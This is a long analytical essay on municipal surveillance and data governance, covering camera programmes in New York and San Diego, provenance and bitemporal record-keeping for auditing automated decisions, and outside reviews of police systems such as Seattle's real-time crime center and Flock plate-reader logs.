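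The police understandably wanted the link, because officers previously had to collect recordings in person. With live access, they can watch a reported robbery as it happens and may be able to rule out a suspect sooner. But officials could not tell the council how often the cameras had helped police respond to a crime, or whether they had made anyone safer. A public defender testified that police had labelled one of her clients a gang member after watching him with friends and relatives on housing cameras.

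Tenants could not have consented by accepting the free internet, since nobody had told them about the cameras. Refusing it would not have kept them from being filmed, because the cameras cover the whole development, including people who pay for their own connection. Tenants could avoid the cameras by moving out, but few can afford to rent elsewhere in New York.

### San Diego's streetlights

If individuals can't meaningfully consent to a camera on a public street, an elected council might decide for them. San Diego has tried this twice, and its council had very different amounts of information each time.

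In December 2016 the city council approved a plan costing about $30 million to install more efficient streetlights and put sensors on more than 3,000 of them. The sensors included cameras, and software converted their images into counts of vehicles and pedestrians. The city expected lower energy bills and better data on traffic and parking. Its publicity also mentioned helping first responders, but the council did not debate police use of video.

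In August 2018, detectives investigating a killing downtown realised that a streetlight might have filmed it, and they obtained the video. The police were soon using the streetlights regularly, in well over a hundred investigations by early 2020. Many residents first heard about this in 2019. The police wrote their own limits on this use. They asked for recordings after a crime instead of watching live, and the sensors overwrote unclaimed video after five days. But in 2020 the police also used the cameras to investigate incidents during protests against police violence.

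The mayor cut off police access in September 2020. The cameras kept recording because the city couldn't switch them off without also turning off the streetlights, which shared their power supply.

In 2022 the council passed an ordinance on surveillance technology. Before a department acquires or uses such technology, it generally has to publish a use policy and a report on the technology's likely effects, submit both to a volunteer Privacy Advisory Board, and get the council's approval. It must then report every year on how it has used the technology.

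In 2023 the police applied to put cameras and plate readers on 500 streetlights. The advisory board recommended rejecting the plan, but the council approved it. The ordinance had arguably done part of its job, though some campaigners took the approval as proof that it had failed. In 2016 the council had voted for a project to save energy, which ended up giving the police cameras. This time it voted explicitly for police cameras after hearing the objections in public, and anyone who disliked the decision knew which members to vote against.

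### Whether a council can decide for everyone

The best argument for collective approval is that a street camera can't film only the people who agree to it. If 1,000 people pass it each day and each has a 99 percent chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them agree is 0.99^1,000, or about one in 23,000. Requiring everyone's consent would therefore rule out almost every camera, even useful ones, but if no consent were required, the police would make the choice. Elected officials already decide other shared questions for cities, such as where to allow traffic or noise.

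A council can also do what no resident could do alone, such as demand to see a contract, hire an expert, insist on a deletion date or refuse to pay. These powers are of little use if officials can ignore them. New York's technology office never gave the council's technology committee the Big Apple Connect contracts, despite repeated requests. The committee got them only after a small telecom company sued for their release.

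Vague proposals are a common problem. A council that approves "sensors" to "improve city services" has agreed to almost any use of them, much like a customer who accepts a privacy policy covering all matters of public importance. Sacramento's council passed rules on cannabis growing in 2012, and SMUD's elected board approved smart meters, but neither authorised police to search electricity data for cannabis. The police captain and the utility arranged the searches between themselves about two years later.

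Even a precise approval goes out of date when somebody connects the equipment to something new. New York City's surveillance law requires police to publish their policies but does not give the council a vote on each technology. The police said they did not have to make a new disclosure about the housing cameras because they had "only changed the method" of access. The cameras were indeed old, but a camera affects the people it films very differently when thousands of officers can open it from their desks instead of having to visit it.

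A council could require a new vote whenever a department adds a data source, a recipient or a type of analysis. That rule would have required votes on the New York link and San Diego's first use of video, but it would also create a lot of work. San Diego's departments had hundreds of existing technologies that might need review. The city council extended the deadline for reviewing them, and in early 2024 it exempted more of them from the ordinance.

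Better procedures do less to stop a majority from approving surveillance that falls mostly on a minority. Suppose a council has nine members and most of the cameras would go in two districts. The other seven members can approve them with little effect on their own voters. Big Apple Connect serves more than 300,000 residents in a city of over eight million, so public housing tenants could easily lose a citywide vote about cameras in their own hallways. A council could give the affected districts a separate hearing or a stronger vote, though residents there may disagree with each other. People in a building with frequent robberies may want the cameras more than anyone else does.

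EFF says owners of Asian descent received more than 85 percent of Sacramento's fines for home cannabis growing, which came to nearly $100 million in two years. It also says a police official removed the non-Asian names from one of SMUD's lists before passing it on. SMUD denies taking part in any such selection and says there is no evidence of institutional bias. Judge Chang's ruling does not settle the matter, because neither of the claims she decided was a discrimination claim.

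Individual rights can protect people even when a majority is willing to have them watched. Two residents ended Sacramento's zip-code lists by enforcing a privacy statute, without persuading the council or the utility's board. But the ruling came more than three years after they filed the lawsuit, and their lawyers worked almost 2,200 hours. According to EFF, the case was difficult partly because SMUD had not kept much of what it sent to the police, so the lawyers had to subpoena other local agencies to find out what it had disclosed.

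## Tracing a decision back to its data

The lawyers who challenged Sacramento's electricity lists proved the practice was unlawful, but checking any one tip from years earlier would have been much harder because so many of the utility's records were missing.

A system is auditable if someone outside it can reconstruct a past decision and test it. Transparency, in its narrow sense, means publishing that a system exists, and explanation means giving reasons to the person affected. A city can provide both without its system being auditable. It might describe its inspection ranking on its website and tell an owner by letter that high water use, a complaint and a fire call put their building on the list. If the complaint was about the house next door, the letter would still describe the calculation accurately, but the owner could not use it to show the mistake.

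*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) applies auditability to AI agents and calls only for authorised parties to be able to reconstruct and verify what an agent did. By that standard, a city can make its decisions auditable without opening its files to everyone.

Between the 2011–12 and 2015–16 school years, Houston's school district based a significant part of a teacher's evaluation on a score that a private company calculated from pupils' test results, and teachers could lose their jobs over it. The company kept its method secret, so neither the teachers nor the district could see how it arrived at a score (Education Week, 2017). In May 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' due-process claim go ahead, and the district later settled. According to Courthouse News, the judge said that anything from a data-entry mistake to a fault in the code could make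 a score wrong. *Audrey Amrein-Beardsley Reviews the Court Decision Slamming VAM* (Ravitch, 2017) quotes a passage in which he added that one teacher's wrong score could alter every other teacher's. A teacher could therefore verify her own score only with the data behind all the others. The district could hardly have given that data to every teacher, but it could have let an outside auditor examine it in confidence.

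Explaining a model also leaves out much of what can go wrong outside it. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) argues that records should cover the whole process, from the decision to commission a system to the effects of its results. The idea comes from English administrative law, in which courts mostly ask whether an official decided properly, not whether the decision was right. An official must consider all the relevant information, ignore anything irrelevant and not rely on false facts. A reviewer can apply these tests to a risk score without understanding the model, because they concern the information used to produce the score. For example, a score that counts a complaint about another house fails them, even if the model is good.

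### Provenance

To reconstruct a decision, an auditor needs the provenance of the data, which is its recorded history: where it came from, how it changed and which results used it. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published a general model for such histories in 2013. Moreau and Missier (2013), in *PROV-DM*, build it from three types:

- An entity is a thing with some fixed features, such as a complaint, a meter reading or a score.
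- An activity takes place over time and uses or produces entities. Matching complaints to buildings is an activity.
- An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. Clerks, departments and software can all be agents.

The model also has standard names for the relations between them. A scoring run "used" a complaint, and the resulting score "was derived from" it. If the software "acted on behalf of" the analytics office, the office keeps some responsibility for the outcome. A corrected complaint counts as a new entity that revises the old one, so the history contains both.

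An activity can use something that has no effect on the result. Moreau and Missier give the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. Similarly, a scoring run may read every complaint in the city, while the score for one building depends on only a few. A log of the files the software opened is therefore not enough to show which data affected that score.

*Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) compares three ways database researchers have defined what it means for a result to come from particular records. Why-provenance identifies sets of source records that are sufficient to produce the result, called witnesses. How-provenance also describes how those records combined. Where-provenance identifies the exact place in the source data from which the software copied a value.

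### Working back from a flag

Suppose a city gives an address 2 points for high water use, 3 for a complaint and 2 for a recent fire call, and flags any address that scores 6 or more. On 5 March, the software flags 12 Mill Lane with a score of 7. An inspector visits and finds nothing wrong, the owner objects, and an auditor investigates.

Any two of the three records add up to 5 points at most, so the flag's only witness is the set of all three, and an error in any one of them would be enough to remove the flag. If two people had complained, and the city still gave only 3 points for complaints, the flag would have two minimal witnesses, one for each complaint, and would remain if either complaint were removed. How-provenance expresses this as w × f × (c₁ + c₂), where w is the water reading, f is the fire call, and c₁ and c₂ are the complaints. The × means "together with" and the + means "or".

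The auditor finds the mistake through where-provenance. The score of 7 has no where-provenance, because the software computed it instead of copying it. But the "number 12" beside the complaint on the inspector's list does, and the software copied it from a table of links, not from the complaint. The caller had only mentioned "the house by the bakery", and the matching software had chosen number 12 with a link probability of 82 percent. On 20 March a clerk rang the caller, who said she had meant number 14, so number 12 should have had 4 points.

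The auditor could discover this only if the city had kept the following:

| What the city kept | Content | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Fire call | Smoke alarm at number 12 | Call and record on 20 February |
| Water reading | High use at number 12 | February's use, recorded on 1 March |
| Complaint, version 1 | "The house by the bakery" | Call and record on 2 March |
| Link | Number 12, probability 82% | 3 March |
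| Scoring model, version 3 | Points of 2, 3 and 2, threshold of 6 | In force since 1 January |
| Score | 7, flagged | 5 March |
| Complaint, version 2 | Number 14 | Call on 2 March, recorded on 20 March |

The auditor needs the first version of the complaint to see that the caller never gave a house number, the link probability to see that the match was doubtful, and the model version to rule out that the city has changed the points since March.

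The city should also keep the query that produced the list. Cheney and colleagues show that two queries can return identical results but copy a value from different places, so an auditor who guesses at the query may trace the house number to the wrong table.

### Why the corrected data give a different answer

Suppose the city stored only the current version of each record. If the auditor reran the scoring in April, number 12 would get 4 points and no flag. That score is right, but the auditor could not tell from it whether the inspector came because of a bad link, faulty software or somebody tampering with the list.

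The solution is to store two times for each fact: the event time, when it was true in the world, and the recording time, when the database contained it. Jensen and Snodgrass (1996), in *Semantics of Time-Varying Information*, call these valid time and transaction time. For the complaint, the city would store two rows:

| Building | Event time | Recorded | Replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number 12 | 2 March | 3 March | 20 March |
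| Number 14 | 2 March | 20 March | Still current |

Event time alone can't separate these rows, because both describe the same call. If the auditor asks for the data as recorded on 5 March, the software uses the first row and the score is 7. For the data as it stands today, it uses the second row and the score is 4. The first score reflects the information the city had when it sent the inspector, and the second shows whether the visit was justified.

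Staff can revise an event time (when something happened) whenever they learn more, but they must never revise a recording time (when the database stored it), because that would misstate what the database contained in the past. When staff make a correction, the software marks the old row as replaced and adds a new one, so the old facts remain in the database.

Snodgrass's *A Case Study of Temporal Data* follows a Boston apartment through a mortgage company's records for January 2010. The company recorded on the 10th that Eva Nielsen had bought the apartment, and on the 15th that Peter Olsen had bought it from her. On the 28th, it learned that Peter had bought it on the 12th. By the corrected records, Peter owned the apartment on 14 January, but anyone who consulted the database that day would have found Eva listed as the owner. Financial firms often keep both the date a fact became true and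 the date it was recorded, according to TDWI's *The Bitemporal Problem* (2026), because they may have to defend a report whose figures they later corrected.

Keeping old data is not enough if the calculation itself can vary. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) discusses this problem in trading software built on language models. An auditor who replays a decision and gets a different result can't tell whether the cause is randomness in the model, a new version or a changed input. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) describes a similar problem at the social network X, where a language model labels each post once and the system stores the label. An auditor who runs the model again may get a different label. A city that uses a language model to sort complaints should therefore keep the label it acted on, as well as the complaint and the model version.

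Even an exact replay shows only that the software followed its rule. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that many logs contain enough to repeat a decision but not enough to judge whether the process was appropriate. At Mill Lane the arithmetic was correct, but treating an 82 percent link as certain was questionable. Weighting the complaint by its link probability would not have prevented the flag, because 0.82 × 3 is 2.46 and the total would still have been 6.46. Having a clerk check doubtful links before scoring would probably have prevented it.

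### Corrections that don't reach the copies

The clerk corrected the complaint in the complaints office's database. If the scoring office works from a copy, it may keep using the uncorrected complaint until someone sends an update.

In July 2004 an investigator in Coffee County, Alabama, asked whether neighbouring Dale County had a warrant for Bennie Herring. A Dale County clerk found one in the sheriff's database, and officers arrested Herring and found methamphetamine and a pistol. But a court had recalled the warrant five months earlier, and nobody had entered the recall in the database. Coffee County had asked for a faxed copy, and the mistake came to light within 15 minutes because the clerk could not find the original. In *Herring v. United States* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled five to four that prosecutors could use the evidence because the error was isolated negligence, not systemic.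 A defendant can't prove that a fault is systemic from one wrong record, and would need an audit of many records to learn how often corrections go missing.

Jensen and Snodgrass suggest keeping a separate recording time for each database that receives a fact. If the complaints office recorded the correction on 20 March and the scoring office on 3 April, an auditor could see that a flag made on 25 March came from an out-of-date copy.

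Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018), in *Decision Provenance*, observe that people usually lose sight of data once it passes to another organisation. They want records that make it possible to trace a decision back to its sources and a source forward to everything it affected. At Mill Lane, forward tracing would lead to number 14, which should have had 3 more points. If it already had 4, the bad link kept it off the list. The owner of number 12 has a reason to report the mistake, but nobody at number 14 is likely to know about it.

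Agencies also copy flags from one another. Brandes points out in *Record Sufficiency* (2026) that people read too much into a status when nobody has recorded its limits. If the housing department copies the word "flagged" into its own files, its staff may take it to mean "dangerous", and correcting the complaint won't remove the word from those files.

EU law gives people a right to have their data erased in some circumstances, which can conflict with keeping the records needed to trace a decision. A city can honour the right fully only if it knows who received copies, and a database that keeps every old version is designed to retain deleted data. But if the city erases the complaint completely, nobody can reconstruct the flag. The city could often erase the caller's name and number and keep the date, the link and the 3 points, which are enough to recalculate the score.

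### Testing the parts and testing the whole

Agencies tend to test their own part of a system. Suppose a system has three steps (recording a complaint, matching it to a building and computing a score) and each is right 95 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, all three steps are right in about 86 percent of cases (0.95³). With ten such steps, the figure falls to about 60 percent.

Errors may not be independent. All three steps are right 85 percent of the time if they never fail on the same case, and 95 percent of the time if they always fail on the same cases, perhaps because some addresses cause trouble at every step. Testing each step separately can't show how much the failures overlap. It can also miss faults that arise between steps, such as the mismatch in New York's ambulance times.

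A chain can also contain an error and still lead to the right decision, because many addresses are far from the threshold. But even a low error rate can make a large share of the flagged addresses wrong. Suppose 10,000 addresses should each have 4 points, and the matching software wrongly attaches a complaint to 1 percent of them, which puts 100 addresses on the list by mistake. If another 200 addresses belong on the list, a third of it is wrong.

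An auditor can measure this directly by tracing random samples of flagged and unflagged addresses back to their data sources. The method works only if every step has left a record. Cobbe and colleagues warn that incomplete records can mislead investigators about where a problem lies. For example, if only the scoring software keeps a log, investigators are likely to look for the fault there.

### False records

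An auditor also needs to know that nobody has changed the records since they were written. *AuditWeave* (2026) treats this as a separate problem from provenance. A common solution gives each log entry a short code computed from its contents and the previous entry's code. If someone alters an old entry, its code and all the later ones no longer match the log's contents. An outsider who already holds a copy of the latest code can detect the change, even if whoever made it recalculated every code in the log.

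This doesn't help if the entry was false from the start. Brandes tested an automatic format check on 164 faulty versions of three invented decision records. The check rejected every version with a required field missing and accepted all the others, including one in which the fields for the rule, the limits and the way to challenge the decision were present but empty. Sacramento's preprinted forms could have passed such a check.

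Keeping records can also change how people behave. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners in which most of those who had noticed a change called it positive, but some described colleagues adjusting the timing or content of records, or falsifying them. If two agencies log the same exchange separately, an auditor could compare a utility's list of disclosures with the police's list of requests, and a false entry would have to appear in both to escape notice.

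### The cost of keeping records

Scores take far less storage than raw sensor data. If a city scored 300,000 buildings every night and kept one kilobyte about each, it would add about 110 gigabytes a year, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Ten thousand road detectors reporting every ten seconds would add more than 31 billion readings a year, and video would take far more space. A city could reasonably keep full records for decisions about people and only summaries for traffic signals.

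Choosing what to record is hard because, as Singh and colleagues note, capturing every movement of data can produce an extremely large and complex history, while recording only what programmers chose can miss something important. Two-time tables also take more work to program. In Snodgrass's example, changing the apartment's owner took about 31 lines of conventional database code. Teradata, which published the case study, sells software that needs only a few lines.

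The most serious drawback is the risk to privacy. To show why number 12 had 7 points, the city has to keep a household's water use, a neighbour's complaint and a fire call in one file. The aggregation argument applies to that file as much as to the score. The city would need a similar file for every address it scored, including those it never flagged, and other agencies might want to use the files for their own purposes.

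One alternative is to leave the records with the agencies that made them and store only references to them and codes that reveal any change. An auditor would then bring the records together only to investigate a particular case. But a reference is useless once the agency has deleted the record.

A city could also limit how long it keeps the full history. It might keep the files on flagged addresses until the time for an appeal has passed, and a random sample of the rest to estimate how many dangerous buildings the ranking misses. That would protect most households. But if a tenant at number 14 were hurt in a fire two years later, the city might no longer have the records showing why nobody had inspected the building.

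## What outside reviews of combined police systems have found

Records of how a system reached a decision are of little use until someone outside the agency examines them. Outsiders have examined combined police systems in three main ways. Auditors have reviewed them with a police department's cooperation, inspectors have checked the policies that police must publish by law, and researchers and journalists have obtained access logs, which record who searched a system, when, for what, and the reason they gave. None of these reviews can determine whether the systems reduce crime, because that requires comparing places or cases with and without them.

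### Seattle's real-time crime center

Seattle's center opened in May 2025 as a two-year pilot, and its analysts mostly help officers who are answering 911 calls. The city's 2025–2026 budget included $3.1 million to establish the center and improve emergency responses (Seattle Mayor's Office, 2025). By November 2026, the analysts could directly open video from more than 500 cameras (Barnett, 2026, *Long-Awaited Report Recommends Limits on Real Time Crime Center*). These cameras belong to the police, the city's transportation department and a few businesses. Private owners have registered about 900 more cameras at 159 locations and give police video on request.

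Fusus, a software platform from Taser maker Axon, brings the sources together. Axios' *Seattle expands real-time surveillance tools* (2025) describes a single live map of emergency calls, officers' positions, plate readings and video. The software can search the video for objects, such as a vehicle, a bag or clothing of a certain colour. When police tested it by searching for a person in grey trousers and a grey shirt, it returned a pigeon. Seattle bars police from using facial recognition. In March 2026 the police decided to switch off the plate readers on about 400 patrol cars, because a new state law bans them around schools, courthouses and some other places.

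That month Mayor Katie Wilson paused most of a planned camera expansion and chose the Policing Project, a group at New York University's law school, to audit the center's privacy and data governance. Critics questioned the choice because of the group's funders and track record, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Who’s Keeping an Eye on Seattle’s Surveillance Cameras?* (2026).

The group had ties to both the police department and its supplier, Axon. PubliCola's *What Is the NYU Policing Project* (2026) reported that Seattle's police chief had joined the group's advisory board in late 2025 and resigned only after the city had chosen the group for the audit. Axon had paid for the group's work on the company's ethics board from 2019 to 2022. The group gave up that role when Axon announced plans for drones armed with Tasers. Its earlier work suggests that it is willing to embarrass a police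 department. In Baltimore, where police were supposed to delete aerial images after 45 days, its auditors discovered that they were keeping the images more or less indefinitely, a practice not disclosed in the written policy.

The auditors of Seattle's Real-Time Crime Center worked for eight months with people inside and outside the city government and published a 77-page report on 9 November 2026. They made 19 recommendations but took no position on whether the center should continue or expand, according to KIRO 7's *Audit identifies gaps in safeguards for Seattle's Real-Time Crime Center* (2026). They did not assess the license plate readers, which were switched off, or the system's defences against hackers, as Sundberg notes in *Wilson Greenlights Expansion of Surveillance in Seattle* (2026). They also did not test whether the center solves crimes.

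### Rules that nobody had written down

The auditors thought the center's governance had a solid foundation, but many of the safeguards were habits or promises that the police could have changed without telling anyone.

| Subject | What police did or said | What the rules left open | What the auditors proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary video | Deleted it after five days | Police could keep it for up to 30 days | A binding five-day limit |
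| Video saved for a case | Kept it indefinitely | No date for deletion | Deletion once police no longer need it |
| Reasons for using the center | Included misdemeanours of all kinds | Policy mentions "serious and violent" crimes without defining them | Clear standards for access |
| New software features | Relied on Axon's commitment to leave them off by default | The commitment was informal | More openness about features |
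| Retracing a person's movements | Said they did not do it | No rule against it | A warrant, except in emergencies |

Another agency that obtains a court order for the video today could get six times as much under a 30-day limit as under a five-day limit. Storing evidence indefinitely is a bigger risk, because the collection grows every year and anyone can request it under the state's public records law without giving a name or a reason. But deleting evidence can also harm people who have been wrongly convicted, who may need the video years later. "No longer needed" would therefore have to mean that the time for appeals has passed, and perhaps that a longer period has passed for serious crimes.

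The auditors also wanted the police to fix unlogged AI searches, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NYU audit urges warrants for Seattle police surveillance video* (2026). Without a log entry, an auditor can't find out who ran a search or why. Logging is especially important for searches by clothing or bag, because these may return several people unrelated to the case.

Seattle's auditor and its Office of Inspector General had already found problems with what was connected to the center. *Recent SPD Surveillance Audits Highlight Overreach, Vulnerabilities* (Sundberg, 2026) reports that their reviews found unauthorised traffic cameras streaming to the police, federal agencies with access to data from the transportation department's cameras, and private cameras without safeguards. The inspector general's review, quoted in Through the Static's *OIG analysis of Seattle’s surveillance systems finds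 gaps in guardrails* (2026), concluded that police and city leaders "did not sufficiently consider integration of private cameras" when they developed and approved the center. To catch an unauthorised stream, a reviewer has to compare a list of approved cameras with a list of connected ones, which requires little judgement.

### A warrant for retracing someone's path

The most disputed recommendation would generally require police to get a warrant before using several cameras to trace a person's movements. The auditors regard this as a search in the constitutional sense. They would make exceptions when officers are responding to an event and need to prevent injury, the loss of evidence or a suspect's escape. Police could still look at the cameras at a crime scene without a warrant to see who had been there.

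The police advertise a case from February 2026 in which an analyst was using a camera to check on someone who had reportedly overdosed. The analyst noticed a man nearby whose clothes matched those of a suspect in an assault two weeks earlier, and officers arrested him within the hour. The analyst saw the man live, so the arrest did not require retracing his route.

Max Isaacs of the Policing Project called the warrant "a hard pill" for the police, but argued that it would not impede investigations, because officers with a good reason can go to a judge. His argument is persuasive once detectives have a suspect, but less so at the start of a case, when they may want to follow an unknown person from the scene because they do not yet have the evidence a judge would require. The recommendation would therefore hinder some investigations, and how much depends on how readily judges would accept presence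 at the scene as grounds for following someone further.

The police replied that they don't retrace people's movements. In *Wilson Says Expanding Police Surveillance System Will Help Make Seattle* (2026), a spokesman told Barnett that following someone from camera to camera would be too cumbersome with the current technology. But according to her article on the audit, the auditors said officers at the center do go back through video to track suspects. The police and the auditors may be describing different things, since officers can look for a suspect in one earlier clip without reconstructing a route. A complete log of searches could show whether officers do both.

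If the police are right, a warrant rule would barely affect their work today. It would begin to matter when better software makes tracking easy, but by then the department would have an established practice to defend, which is a good reason to adopt the rule early.

### The mayor's decision

On 10 November, the day after the audit came out, Wilson announced that the city would turn the cameras near its stadiums back on and add cameras in two more neighbourhoods. Her announcement did not mention the warrant. KIRO 7's *Mayor Wilson moves forward with turning on Seattle police cameras* (2026) reported that the city would spend several months working through the recommendations, including those on retention and access.

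The police had already committed to some of the promised safeguards, in 2024 to a public dashboard on the center's use and in 2025 to a single surveillance policy, but had finished neither. The city council had approved the expansion and the auditors had not opposed it, so Wilson could go ahead. But she gave up much of her leverage over the police by expanding before the rules were complete.

She also said that if a law enforcement agency made a demand the city could not legally refuse, the city would shut the cameras down for at least 60 days. This would limit what the agency could obtain later, but the video it had already demanded would be protected only if the city had deleted it before the demand arrived. The campaign group Community Not Cameras objected that a written policy does not stop a subpoena, and Wilson accepted that some risk would remain even if the city adopted all 19 recommendations.

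### What New York has to publish

New York's Domain Awareness System is older and much larger. Levine, Tisch and colleagues (2017), some of them officials responsible for building the system, describe its development from 2008 in *The New York City Police Department's Domain Awareness System*. The system combines data from cameras, plate readers, gunshot detectors and radiation sensors with records of emergency calls, arrests, summonses and warrants. Officers can search much of this from their phones. At the time of the paper, the system held about two billion plate readings, 54 million emergency calls and 11 million arrest records.

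Since 2020 a city law, the Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology Act, has required the police to publish a policy for each surveillance technology. The policy must describe what the technology can do, the rules for its use, how long police keep the data, who outside the department may receive it, and how the department supervises its staff. The police must publish a draft policy at least 90 days before using a new technology and take public comments. The city's inspector general for the police audits compliance every year.

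An outsider can check some things from these documents alone. In their 2021 policies, the police gave a five-year retention period for plate readings. Anyone could compare that with the limits in other jurisdictions, such as the 21 days allowed under Washington State's new law. A defence lawyer can ask why an officer departed from a published rule. A journalist who learns of an unlisted data source can show that the policy was incomplete.

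A policy describes what officers are supposed to do, but not how many searches they ran last year, how many of those searches concerned people not suspected of anything, or whether the police deleted plate readings after five years. The inspector general reported in 2022 that the police had grouped several technologies under single policies, which let them start using a new one without disclosing it separately. The policies also described sharing with other agencies only in general terms. The police rejected most of the inspector general's recommendations, and in 2025 the city council changed the law to require more detail. Even a detailed policy can omit a new connection, such as the one to the public housing cameras.

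An audit of computer controls, such as the one the city comptroller has carried out on the system, can establish facts that the public can't obtain and that policies don't contain. An auditor can compare the list of active accounts with the payroll to find people who have left the department but can still log in, or test whether supervisors review what their officers search for. Strong controls keep out people without an account, but an officer with a valid password can still look up a neighbour, and someone has to read the searches to find that officer.

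### What access logs show

Police departments that use the same plate-reader company can often search one another's cameras, so the logs may show which outside agencies have used a city's data. Flock, the company whose databases figured in the Oklahoma case, can produce two lists for a department. An organisation audit lists searches by the department's own officers on any network. A network audit lists every search of the department's cameras, including searches by other agencies.

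The Daily Herald asked for both lists in Snohomish County, north of Seattle. Its *Records* reports that federal agencies directly accessed the networks of Lake Stevens, Marysville, Mill Creek and Mukilteo hundreds of times from January to June. Mukilteo's cameras did not start working until 30 April, and Mill Creek's not until 29 September, so every federal search of Mill Creek's network in those months found nothing there. A reader who sees the number of queries in a log but doesn't know when the cameras started working will overestimate how much data changed hands.

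Adding up several cities' logs creates a similar problem, because a single search of the whole national network appears in the log of every department that shares its cameras. Fifty towns could each report the same federal search, and adding their logs would count it fifty times. A researcher has to match the entries by time, agency and stated reason before counting them, which is a form of record linkage.

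In *Leaving the Door Wide Open*, the University of Washington's Center for Human Rights (2025) used such records to study how federal immigration authorities gained access to police networks. Washington law limits how much local police may help with immigration enforcement. The researchers found that at least eight police agencies in the state shared their networks directly with the US Border Patrol at some point in 2025. The Border Patrol also appeared to have searched the networks of at least ten departments that had not explicitly allowed it. In other cases, local officers seemed to have run searches on behalf of immigration authorities.

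*Washington police data gaps let the feds in, report finds* (Axios, 2025) describes findings that suggest some of the searches may have violated state law. The logs are strong evidence of who had access, which several police departments hadn't known. They are much weaker evidence of a violation, because the Border Patrol also investigates crimes such as smuggling, and log entries often don't show which kind of case a search was for.

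Some cities withhold this evidence. Arlington, also in Snohomish County, refused to give the newspaper its network audit, which would have let residents check who had looked at them. The city said the audit was not a public record. It did release the list of its own officers' searches, so residents could check what their police had looked for elsewhere.

### Stated reasons as evidence

Officers type their own reasons into a search log, and those reasons can be false. In 2024 The Wichita Eagle reported that the police chief of Sedgwick, a small town in Kansas, had used Flock cameras to track his former girlfriend and her new boyfriend. He had searched for their vehicles 228 times in about four months and entered a reason each time, such as a missing child or a drug investigation. To someone who read only the log, the searches would have looked like legitimate police work. The repetition was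 a better clue than the reasons, because few genuine cases require anyone to look up the same two cars more than once a day.

A frank reason for a search can reveal more. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that an officer in Texas had searched more than 83,000 cameras, including some in states where abortion is legal, giving as his reason that a woman had had an abortion. The sheriff said that her family feared for her safety. Documents that emerged later showed that his office had opened a death investigation concerning the fetus. If the officer had typed "investigation", as many others do, the search would probably have gone unnoticed, so publishing such cases may lead officers to enter less detail.

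Software can block a search until the officer fills in the required fields. The City of SeaTac, near Seattle, reports that its police can no longer run a Flock search without entering a case number and a reason. The case number is more useful than the reason because an auditor can look it up and see whether that case involved the car the officer searched for.

A random-sample audit would not take long. Suppose a department runs 10,000 searches a year, and an auditor compares 200 of them with the case files. If all 200 are proper, the auditor can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1.5 percent of all searches are improper (the upper limit is roughly three divided by the sample size). Up to 150 searches could still be improper, and the sample could easily miss one officer's obsessive searches. The auditor should also look for unusual patterns, such as repeated searches for one car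 or searches outside an officer's working hours. Both checks require the case files, which outsiders rarely get. Journalists and civil liberties groups can identify suspicious entries, but someone with official access usually has to confirm them.

### What Seattle's crime figures mean

About 300 American communities now have real-time crime centers. Police usually defend them by citing the crimes they have helped solve, but Seattle's figures show that this number depends heavily on how "help" is defined.

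The Seattle Police Department's *New Analysis* (2026) covers 220,000 responses to 911 calls over nine months. It reports that officers were three times more likely to make an arrest when they worked with the center's analysts. In the title, the department instead describes the effect as tripling the odds of an arrest, which is a smaller increase. If police normally make an arrest in 30 percent of cases, the odds are 3 to 7. Tripling the odds gives 9 to 7, or an arrest rate of 56 percent, while tripling the likelihood gives 90 percent.

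On either reading, the analysts may not be the cause. The department describes no adjustment for the type of call, and analysts are probably more likely to help with crimes in progress, in which an arrest is easier anyway. Suppose police make an arrest in 30 percent of calls about crimes in progress and 5 percent of the rest, and that analysts have no effect at all:

| | In progress | Other calls | Arrests | Arrest rate |
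|---|---|---|---|---|
| With an analyst | 600 | 400 | 180 + 20 = 200 | 20% |
| Without an analyst | 600 | 8,400 | 180 + 420 = 600 | 6.7% |

The arrest rate is three times as high with an analyst, only because of the mix of calls. The bias could also go the other way if analysts concentrate on difficult cases, such as shootings without witnesses. The department could learn more by comparing calls made when the center is open with similar calls made between 3 and 8 a.m., when it is closed, though crime in those hours may differ too.

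According to the auditors, the police count a case as supported if an analyst took any action, such as checking one camera, even if it produced nothing useful. By that definition, the center assisted in 17 homicide cases in 2025, and police closed ten of them. Interim police chief Andre Sayles defended the center in November by saying it had helped solve 17 homicides, KIRO 7 reported.

A better measure would record whether the video was useful. *The Value of CCTV Surveillance Cameras as an Investigative Tool* (Ashby, 2017) reports this for 251,195 crimes on Britain's railways. Investigators had video in 45 percent of cases and found it useful in 29 percent of all cases, so the video was not useful in about a third of the cases that had it. For most types of crime, cases with useful video were considerably more likely to be solved. That is encouraging for cameras in general, but the results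 may not carry over to streets, because railway stations have far more cameras and fewer exits.

Sayles also said that the cameras were a big part of the reason Seattle had no homicides in June 2026, during the football World Cup. One month without homicides is weak evidence for this, because a city that averages three a month would have none about 5 percent of the time by chance, or about three months in every five years. The World Cup also brought extra police and different crowds.

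### Studies with a comparison

A few researchers have compared districts or cases with and without real-time crime centers. *Real-Time Crime Centers in Chicago* (Hollywood, McKay and colleagues, 2019), published by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, examines crime in the city's police districts. *Do Real-Time Crime Centers Improve Case Clearance?* (Arietti, 2024) examines the same centers and how often police solved crimes. *Does the Rapid Deployment of Information to Police Improve Crime Solvability?* (Guerette and Przeszlowski, 2023) compares violent crimes that involved Miami's center with similar ones that did not. The broadest evidence on cameras alone is *CCTV Surveillance for Crime Prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019), which combines 40 years of evaluations.

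| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hollywood and colleagues | Chicago districts with and without centers | 3 to 17% less crime, depending on the type |
| Arietti | Chicago districts before and after their centers opened | Clearance up 5% for violent and 12% for property crime |
| Guerette and Przeszlowski | Matched violent crimes in Miami | 66% higher odds of clearance |
| Piza and colleagues | Areas with and without cameras | 13% less crime, but no significant fall in violent crime |

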